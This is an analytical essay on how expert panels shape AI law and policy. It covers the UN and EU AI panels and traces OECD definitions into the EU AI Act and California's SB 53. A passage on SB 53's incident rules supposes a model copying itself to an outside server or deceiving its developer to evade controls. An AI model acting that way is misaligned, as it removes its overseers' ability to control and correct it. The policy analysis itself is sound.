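A government can get a convenient answer from a panel by choosing the right members, without pressuring them. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the EU group's 52 experts, or 26 including lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organisations. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, as did a lobbying association that represented SAP, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, thought industry had too much influence, and members said that industry used it to remove the term "red lines" from the guidelines.

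Something similar may have happened on the climate panel. Bernstein notes that most of the economists governments approved for its second major assessment, published in 1995, were mainstream. Few were ecological economists, who are more inclined to see natural limits to growth. The panel's policy work accordingly concentrated on economic efficiency. But mainstream economists greatly outnumber ecological ones, so an impartial selection might have produced much the same group. A lopsided membership is a reason to compare drafts and see what was removed, but it proves little without that comparison.

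Keeping powerful interests off a panel also has a drawback. Grundmann observes that some opponents of climate policy, unable to influence who sat on the panel, paid for dissenting scientists, and that a few of these scientists were enough to dominate American public opinion. A panel may produce a stronger text by excluding industry, but then face a better-funded attack from outside.

Those who appoint experts also cannot fully control them. The Commission appointed Metzinger, and his criticism carried weight largely because he had taken part in the discussions.

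## The view that influence depends on how a panel is built and who receives its work

Haas and the sceptics each make a general claim about expert advice, but a third group of researchers expects its influence to vary from panel to panel, because recipients decide how seriously to take a report partly by how experts produced it. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) argued in *Information as Influence* that users respond to an assessment according to its salience, credibility and legitimacy. If they are right, the same finding can change policy in one country and have no effect in another.

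### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An assessment is salient if users think it helps with the choices they face, credible if they believe the science, and legitimate if they consider the process fair. *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, a National Academies review of environmental assessments, associates legitimacy with giving a say to everyone the results may affect and seriously considering all their views under rules they accept.

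Users can judge the same panel by very different standards. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection to its legitimacy that better science would not answer. Britain was more concerned with credibility, and urged the members to agree and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China raised a question of salience, as it wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity.

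Scientists tend to trust an assessment that follows the norms of their profession, such as peer review, but people who stand to lose money or jobs from the resulting policy may not. The National Academies add that people often argue about facts when they really disagree about values, such as how much to spend on avoiding a risk. More evidence will not settle these arguments.

The number of people a panel must convince also depends on its subject. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators mainly affected a few industries, so experts on substitutes could concentrate on those. A proposal to fight climate change with nuclear power could affect the whole public, so it needs much wider acceptance.

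### How raising one quality can lower another

More review makes a report more credible but can make it less salient. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years for the climate panel and three for its counterpart on biodiversity, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Those cycles leave time for extensive checking, but an AI report that took six years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Between its annual reports, the UN's AI panel can publish short thematic briefs, which are more timely but go through less scientific scrutiny.

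Letting governments approve a report's text can make the report more legitimate but less credible. Governments then have less reason to reject it later, but readers may suspect that diplomats removed inconvenient findings. The National Academies therefore consider it critical that scientists keep a veto over the scientific content when governments review a report.

Making a process more legitimate can also make its results less salient. A process that needs broad agreement tends to avoid the question of who should bear the costs of a policy, because participants seldom agree on how much a loss to one group counts against a gain to another. Yet a finance minister designing a carbon tax may need an answer to that question more than another estimate of warming.

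The three qualities do not always conflict. Asking people in a flood-prone district what happens when the river rises can make a study both fairer and more accurate. Clark and colleagues also write that an assessment has to reach a threshold on each quality. If users already trust a panel's science, the panel may therefore gain more from publishing before a decision than from another round of review.

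A weakness of this theory is that it can explain almost any failure after the fact. If a government ignores a report, a researcher can always conclude that the government found it irrelevant or unfair. Researchers can test the theory only if they ask users for their opinion of a panel before knowing whether those users will act on its work.

Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021) object in *Effectively empowering* that people have reduced the three qualities to a checklist. They would rather ask whom an assessment helps to act. For example, governments negotiate the summaries of global environmental reports, but campaigners and companies have no seat in the negotiations. A process can satisfy every diplomat and still produce little that a city government or a company can use.

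Maas and colleagues also cite a long-term study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The Commission's influence ranged from rapid adoption of its recommendations to a diffuse effect that nobody could separate from other causes. Such different results from a single body suggest that a panel's design only partly explains its influence.

### Policy openings

The political scientist John Kingdon contributed another part of this view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues came to the attention of the US federal government. Kingdon described three largely independent processes. Events such as accidents draw attention to problems. Specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone powerful is interested. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to support. When a recognised problem, a workable proposal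 and a favourable political moment coincide, a "policy window" opens, and it often closes quickly. Experts may then see a proposal become law, but probably only if they prepared it before the window opened.

The climate panel's first report was well timed. According to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), the 1990 report served as a basis for negotiating the climate convention. As described earlier, Bernstein found that it had little direct effect on the convention's terms. These findings are compatible because a timely report can give negotiators a common starting point without making them willing to accept large emissions cuts.

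Kingdon's argument also makes it harder to credit a panel with influence. If a window was open, legislators might have adopted any competent proposal they had, and the panel's may have been the most readily available. Panels cannot predict very well when a window will open, but a panel that reports every year is more likely to have something current to offer when it opens.

### Panels whose summaries governments approve

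In the climate and biodiversity panels, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports, and a smaller bureau administers them. In the climate panel, the plenary also elects the chair and the bureau, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Non-profit organisations can observe sessions and encourage experts to comment on drafts, but those experts comment in their own names.

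Governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line. A minister whose delegation has accepted a sentence about sea-level rise will find it awkward to dispute that sentence at the next negotiation. This is probably the main advantage of the design, but approval takes time, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

A process that gives every government a say works best for those that can afford to attend every meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a 2026 meeting at which governments still could not agree on the timetable for the next climate assessment. The question had not been on the provisional agenda, so some members with little money had stayed away and others had no mandate to negotiate.

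### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Developing countries wanted a similar design for AI. In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc that Oweke represented, asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. In March it argued that only such a structure could balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. According to Oweke, countries of the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

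Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the negotiations, tried several compromises. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes their first version, from 19 March. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee everything the panel published, and the General Assembly would have elected a 40-member committee to advise them.

The draft of 15 May gave governments a larger role. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a "Plenary on AI" would have met twice a year to discuss and give input on the panel's work. It would also have elected half of a 20-member committee to choose the experts.

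By 4 June, the draft resolution no longer included the plenary or the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that this version also required the panel's report to be non-prescriptive. The draft thus removed a formal channel for governments to comment on the panel's work, while barring the panel from telling them what to do.

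Later drafts dealt more with who could serve. The June text only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but by 17 July the UN General Assembly had a draft that required them to. That draft did not mention nominations by member states. The final resolution, 79/325, directed the Secretary-General to give such nominations "due consideration" and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

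Developing countries therefore gained some say over membership but none over the text. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August, the Group of 77 warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to compromise on its priorities, which still included a strong intergovernmental framework.

Governments kept some less direct control. Members serve three-year terms, and the panel depends partly on voluntary contributions. The UN General Assembly will also review the panel in the session that begins in September 2027, and may then decide whether to continue it. The experts can publish findings that governments dislike, but the panel needs those governments' support to continue.

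### What resolution 79/325 left undefined

The resolution contains no rules for selecting evidence, reviewing drafts, approving the report or settling disagreements. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel had to write its own procedures while preparing its first report.

In June 2026 its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly that the members had decided each of them could read the finished report and either sign off or refuse, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The report would note any refusal, but one person could not block it, and nobody refused.

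The resolution is also vague about conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose them when nominated and keep the disclosures up to date, but the resolution doesn't require the disclosures to be published or anyone to be excluded. Donations to the panel, by contrast, must be public. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies, and doubted whether the panel could stay free of industry influence. That is one in ten, a far smaller share than companies had in the EU's expert group, but the count leaves out academics whose research the industry funds. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would deprive the panel of people with inside knowledge of the most advanced systems.

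In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union asked how the panel managed these conflicts. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that members continually updated their disclosures and that access to documents and meetings was strictly limited. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the lack of published declarations of members' interests, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture by industry. The climate panel keeps such declarations confidential too, but has a standing committee to review them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, which seems the better model for a field with so much commercial money.

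Tucker and colleagues also found that the panel's secretariat was in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke says governments had been unwilling to give that office the job, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. The governments had instead asked for support from across the UN system. This early episode suggests that a panel's design on paper may not reliably show how it will work in practice.

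### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel with a power the UN panel lacks. It can send the regulator a formal warning about a particular model, called a qualified alert. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and the procedure for an alert has five main steps:

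1. Members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request.
2. If they need information from the developer, the member leading the task can ask the Commission to demand it, with the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models for the Commission, can refuse.
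3. A majority of the whole panel must approve the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. It must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons.
4. The AI Office then has two weeks to determine whether it needs to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.
5. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that it can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

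An alert obliges the AI Office to consider a model, but nobody has to act on it, because Article 90 of the AI Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Still, officials who dismissed a warning backed by most of their own scientists would struggle to justify that decision if the model later caused harm.

The EU panel has stricter rules on industry ties than the UN panel. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. But they are less independent of the regulator. The Commission selects them, appoints their chair on the panel's recommendation and provides the secretariat, which must approve the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative appear to do it unpaid.

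The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models between August 2025, when the rules for them took effect, and August 2026, when it gained full investigative powers. The panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months. It had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

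The panel's power to warn the regulator is promising in design, but no qualified alert is publicly known from the panel's first months, and it is unclear whether the panel issued one in the autumn of 2026. Outsiders might not hear of an alert straight away, because the secretariat can withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets.

### Where the three views disagree

The table sets out what to expect on five disputed questions if each view is right.

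| Question | Experts shape what governments want | Interests decide | Design and audience decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts' words reach law? | Yes, along with the reasoning behind them | Yes, if the words cost little or suit the government | Yes, if drafters need a definition and trust its source |
| Do their proposals reach law? | Yes, including some that governments first resisted | Mainly those that governments already wanted | Mainly those that are ready when a policy window opens |
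| Does the need to agree weaken the message? | Only slightly, if the experts share beliefs about causes | Yes, until the powerful can accept it | It depends on who can block the text |
| Do agendas and conduct change? | Yes, as experts gain authority inside governments | Agendas may, but conduct changes only when it pays or the law requires it | Yes, among users who find the work relevant, sound and fair |
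| Do the effects last? | Yes, if experts keep their positions | Only while the balance of interests holds | Only while the work stays current and users trust it |

All three views predict that experts' words will sometimes appear in laws, so finding them there does little to decide between the views. Whether governments adopt experts' proposals is a better test. If a government adopted a costly measure that it had opposed before the experts reported, and neither its voters nor its industries had changed their position, the sceptics would have difficulty explaining it.

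Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel's first report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members had drafted towards the middle of their range of views, even though none could veto the text. This suggests that majority rules reduce the pressure to compromise but do not remove it. Maas and colleagues consider consensus more useful for drawing attention to a problem than for choosing a solution. If so, the need to agree should weaken recommendations more than findings.

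If a practice outlived the government that introduced it, that would be good but not conclusive evidence on the last question. Companies that have already paid to comply may defend a rule because it burdens new competitors, and the rule would then last for reasons that have little to do with experts.

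## Do expert definitions and risk categories end up in law?

Experts' wording does end up in law, most visibly in definitions of AI itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulations, standards and policy documents and traced most of the legal and standards definitions they found to the OECD. A legislature that regulates AI has to define it somehow, so a borrowed definition is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger when the wording shows who borrowed from whom, and when the choice of words changes what the law covers.

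### From a textbook to a recommendation

An OECD expert group adapted its definition of AI from a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, while preparing the organisation's AI principles. The book describes an agent that perceives its surroundings, represents them, reasons and acts. Governments adopted the principles on 22 May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation. The recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

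A month later, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from this text, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the Recommendation.

When governments adopted the experts' definition, they left out the part saying that a system uses inputs from machines or people to perceive its environment, abstracts those perceptions into models, and uses the models to formulate options. The US Congress put a close paraphrase of that part into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, sets the Act's wording beside the OECD's. The Act's drafters evidently had the experts' text, or something copied from it, because two groups are unlikely to have come up with the same sequence of perceiving, abstracting and formulating options independently.

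### The same words in several laws

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. Karathanasis (2023), in *Defining AI Systems*, credits Russell with the new version and lists five reasons for it: to reflect scientists' understanding of a system's objectives, to stress the role of inputs, to cover generative AI, to align with other international work, and to allow for systems that change after release. Russell thought "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" already covered text, images and video, but the revision added "content" to make this clear.

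The table compares both versions with three later texts. The first is Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). The second is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, as quoted in the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The third is SB 53, California's 2025 legislation on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

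| | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What it does | "make predictions" and so on | "infers […] how to generate outputs" | "infers […] how to generate outputs" | "infers […] how to generate outputs" | "infer […] how to generate outputs" |
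| Is "content" a listed output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No outputs listed |
| Environments affected | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |

Small differences in wording show which texts the drafters drew on. The AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition that the 2023 revision replaced, so the EU's definition combines the two versions. California's definition uses "engineered", as does a 2022 ISO/IEC standard on AI vocabulary. The US standards institute, NIST, had already combined that standard's definition with the OECD's in its 2023 guidance on managing AI risks, so California's wording may have come through NIST.

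In the explanatory report to its convention, the Council of Europe (2024) wrote that its definition of an AI system "is drawn from" the OECD's November 2023 version. It said it used that version because of the quality of the work by the OECD and its experts, and because countries need to use the same terms. OECD representatives had also taken part in the negotiations.

One phrase in the same explanatory report probably came from the EU. The report contrasts AI with simpler traditional software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". EU negotiators had used those words in January 2024, months before the convention was adopted, and the European Commission negotiated the convention for the EU.

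### Who led in 2023

The OECD revised its definition while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, so the resemblance between the finished texts does not show who influenced whom. The dates of public drafts are more useful:

- "Content" was among the outputs listed in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which otherwise borrowed heavily from the OECD's 2019 definition.
- "Infers" was in the position that EU member governments agreed in December 2022. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) called their definition slightly narrower than the Commission's.
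- "Explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" were in a European Parliament draft from March 2023, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*.
- "Adaptiveness after deployment" was in none of these drafts. It came with the OECD's revision in November.

Two days after the OECD revised its definition of AI, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) cited a report that the new definition would inform the AI Act. The EU held its final round of political negotiations on the Act on 6–8 December. In its *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Council of the European Union then told member governments that negotiators had changed Article 3(1) to align it more closely with international organisations, "notably the OECD". The final article includes adaptiveness and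 the OECD's wording about inferring outputs from inputs.

The EU and the OECD influenced each other. Several ideas appeared first in EU drafts, the OECD combined them into a single definition, and the EU then adopted much of the result. Sun and colleagues call this a "bidirectional feedback loop", and quote an OECD memorandum saying that the revision was meant to support alignment with work under way in the EU. Fewer of the ideas may have originated in the EU than the public drafts suggest, because European officials take part in the OECD's work and the Parliament's drafters could have seen OECD wording before it was public.

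The phrase in the AI Act that most clearly came from the OECD, "may exhibit adaptiveness", has little legal effect, because a system that never changes after release can still count as AI. "Infers" has more effect because it helps to separate AI from ordinary software, and member governments had proposed it eleven months before the OECD adopted it. They had political reasons to care about that boundary. Biometric Update notes that conservative groups in the Parliament preferred a narrower definition and that left-of-centre politicians had wanted a broader one.

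The OECD's larger contribution was probably the 2019 text. The Commission based its 2021 definition on that text but added an annex listing the techniques that counted as AI. The Parliament and the member governments removed the annex and tried to stay close to the OECD's wording. Without the OECD text, the EU would still have defined AI, but its negotiators would not have had a definition that dozens of governments had already accepted. According to Biometric Update, the Parliament's draft preamble gave "legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance" as the reasons for following the OECD text.

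### A definition that the EU dropped

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of foundation models, which it defined as trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models" and refers to "distinct tasks".

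SB 53 uses the European Parliament's version, defining a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The unusual word "distinctive" makes a shared source very likely, although California's drafters may have found the wording in an intermediate document. The committee says the AI Act inspired the bill, though here California seems to have kept a phrase that European legislators had dropped.

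### The safety report's vocabulary in California

Legislators don't need the vocabulary of the *International AI Safety Report*, so its use in a legislature is evidence that somebody had read the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the report repeatedly when explaining SB 53 to its members before a hearing on 11 September 2025, taking three things from the January 2025 edition and crediting it each time.

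It borrowed the report's three categories of risk. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as fraud with cloned voices or an attack with a biological weapon. Malfunctions are unintended harms from models that people use as intended, including false statements, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and reliance on it, and include job losses, market concentration and the failure of a single system that many services depend on.

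The committee also used the report's definition of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or outdo people at all or nearly all mental tasks. It quoted the report on the "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The committee applied this dilemma to the more speculative risks, including loss of control.

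None of the three appears in the committee's summary of the bill's provisions. The bill has a category of its own, "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

1. Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
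2. Carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evaded the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk overlaps with the report's first two categories but leaves out most of what they contain, including bias and deepfake pornography. It includes none of the report's systemic risks, so putting a million people out of work would not make a model a catastrophic risk under the bill.

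The committee also said the bill was inspired by a bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, the EU's AI Act and the report of a California working group. It did not list the safety report, though that report may have had an indirect effect through the working group. There is also little sign that the safety report's vocabulary changed votes. The committee had already passed an earlier version 10 to 0, and the bill was last amended six days before the hearing.

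The committee's analysis does show that legislative staff treated the report as a reliable account of the subject. They cited its categories and its facts about AI agents, cyberattacks and models that evade oversight. Relying on the report may have saved them from choosing between rival experts. Their use of it counts as citation, the first step on the scale of evidence set out earlier, and is a fairly strong example because they organised their whole explanation around the borrowed terms.

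The AI Act and the safety report also both use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings. Under the Act, a single general-purpose model could be put in the "systemic risk" class because it has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon. The safety report classes that kind of help as malicious use, and uses "systemic" for the effects of many people depending on AI.

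### Loss of control

The safety report lists "loss of control" among its risks, and the phrase also appears in the bill's operative provisions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The third item in the definition of catastrophic risk, a model evading its developer's control, describes much the same risk in different words.

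The match does not show that legislators took the term "loss of control" from the report. It is an ordinary phrase, also used of cars and aircraft, so it is much weaker evidence of borrowing than an odd word like "distinctive". The concern also predates the January 2025 report. The bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. The committee adds that loss of control was one of the concerns that led several hundred experts and company leaders to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Groups that campaign on AI safety supported SB 53, and the phrase could as easily have come from them.

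A more cautious conclusion is that researchers who worry about advanced AI, some of whom worked on the report, made the idea familiar enough to put in a law. That would fit Haas's account of a network whose members share beliefs about a danger. In that case, the idea might well have reached the bill even if governments had never commissioned the report.

Legislators narrowed the term "loss of control" when they adopted it. In the committee's account of the report, it covers scenarios in which a model operates harmfully without a human overseer's direct control. The bill also requires that someone died or was injured. The committee lists this among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents, who included technology industry groups. The amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

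Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer notices within an hour and deletes the copy. Researchers would probably call this a loss of control and want to know about it. The developer would not have to report it under that heading, because nobody was hurt. It would have to report the incident if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that used a security gap without deceiving the developer would not meet that condition.

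### What a common definition changes

A shared definition can remove one subject from a negotiation. The definition of AI had divided the European Parliament, which largely settled its position in March 2023 by moving towards the OECD's definition. In a January 2024 note, the Council of the European Union listed general-purpose models, governance, prohibited uses and law enforcement as the main issues left for the last stage of the AI Act talks. The definition of AI was not on the list, which is modest evidence that the OECD's text helped.

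Shared wording should also reduce the cost of complying with several laws. A company that has worked out whether its product is an AI system under the AI Act can reuse most of that analysis in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law has nearly the same definition. Custis and colleagues cite a 2023 recommendation by the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, that a proposed law should adopt the OECD's definition. This suggests that companies see an advantage in that definition, but it doesn't show how much money it saves them. Sceptics might add that the definition is easy for companies to support because it requires nothing of them.

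Legislatures that adopt the same definition also adopt its faults. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who wrote the collection's entry on the 2023 revision, finds "implicit objectives" unclear and thinks "infers" wrongly suggests thought. Mitchell argues that the definition covers conventional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI, but fits badly with older rule-based systems that researchers have always called AI. The experts' definition alone did not settle which products the EU's law covers. The EU dealt with part of this problem in a recital excluding simple rule-based software, and asked the Commission to write guidelines on applying the definition.

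Mitchell also objects that the revision hid the people who build these systems by removing "human" from "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio made a similar complaint about the UN panel's definition. But a law can hold people responsible even if its definition of AI leaves them out. The AI Act, for example, puts duties on "providers" and "deployers", whom it defines separately as people or organisations.

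Sun and colleagues identify a problem with more practical consequences. The AI Act gives different duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, but the OECD never drew a stable line between the two. In 2019 its experts described a model as a representation of a system's environment. A 2024 OECD memorandum used the word in five ways, including for a component of a system and for any function that turns inputs into outputs. According to the same memorandum, the definition of an AI system deliberately left liability aside. Ambiguity about what a model is does no harm in a recommendation, but it can matter when a court has to decide which company is at fault. In one Chinese case, a court held the developers of the application AlienChat responsible for obscene material because parts they had added to the underlying model had led it to produce that material.

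According to the committee's summary, SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence *model*" the way the OECD defines an AI *system*. Sun and colleagues would limit "model" to the trained parameters and architecture, and would count other components, such as the input and output interface, as part of the system. California's wording blurs this distinction, which makes it harder to say whether a filter that a developer adds around a trained network is part of the model.

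Borrowed definitions can also go out of date. When the OECD revised its definition, US federal law kept the 2019 wording, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and does not mention content. Presidents Biden and Trump used that wording in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, so it has outlasted two changes of government. By that measure, it is one of the most durable effects an expert group on AI has had. Nathan Walker, who wrote the collection's entry on the Act, wants Congress to replace the federal definition.

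The largest limitation is that a definition determines what a law is about but not how much it demands. For prohibited uses of AI, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million. The Council of Europe's convention lets each country decide whether to pass new laws or rely on existing ones. Governments can also delay duties without changing the definition. Colorado postponed its law after passing it, and in 2026 the EU deferred the AI Act's dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

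Legislators bargained more directly over which models should face the strictest rules. EU member governments wanted to presume systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the Parliament wanted a threshold below 10^25, and they settled on 10^25. California set the threshold in SB 53 at 10^26. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore face the EU's extra duties but fall outside SB 53, even though both laws describe AI in almost the same words.

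## Do expert recommendations end up in law? California's frontier AI report

A shared definition of AI puts very little burden on companies. Having to publish safety plans, report accidents and let in auditors burdens them more, so a legislature that adopts such recommendations gives better evidence that experts have influence. California has the best-documented case. In September 2024 its governor vetoed a bill on frontier models and asked experts how the state should proceed. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. Legislative staff described SB 53 at several stages, so outsiders can see which provisions were added after the experts reported and which were later removed.

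### The bill that the governor vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of its successor, SB 1047 covered models that used 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a new state board would have updated the bill's scope and set standards for auditors. If a model caused serious harm, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training, which would be $20 million for a model that used $200 million of computing.

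SB 1047 also included whistleblower protections. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists three more measures: annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people would use a system in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

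That month he asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group. Li, a computer scientist, co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Chayes is dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took comments and released the final version on 17 June.

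### What the working group recommended

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They argued that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on that knowledge, make companies disclose what they find and have outsiders check it. They cited tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking, and oil companies, which played down their own climate research. This left the public and legislators with worse evidence than the companies had.

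The group built on the first full International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, and proposed a response to the evidence dilemma it describes. Legislators who lack the evidence to write detailed rules can still pass laws that produce evidence, such as a requirement to report incidents.

The California group also seems to have passed the international report's ideas on to the legislature. When the Assembly committee summarised the international report, it used the California group's description of loss of control, in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human ...". Committee staff cited the international report separately on other points, so they probably used both reports.

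The table compares the group's main recommendations with the bill that came before them and the law that followed.

| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Companies should disclose risks, safeguards, security and testing | A safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public | Large developers publish a framework and review it yearly; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
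| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering risky acts that break no law | Employees could report violations to the state | Covers dangers as well as violations, but only for staff who deal with critical safety risks |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report |
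| Third-party evaluation | Independent testing, with legal protection for the testers | Annual outside audits | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators; no audit |
| Adjustable thresholds | Use measures that suit the policy, and be ready to replace them | A state board could change the scope | A state department advises and the legislature decides |

SB 53 addresses all five subjects, but on most of them it adopts only part of what the group wanted. On disclosure, for instance, the group named five areas in which companies revealed too little: the sources of their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and the effects of their models once people use them. SB 53 covers safety, security and testing, and another California law already covered training data. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish figures on who uses their models and for what,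 although the group found them most secretive in this area. Developers scored an average of 15 percent on it in a 2024 transparency index.

### What legislators added and then removed

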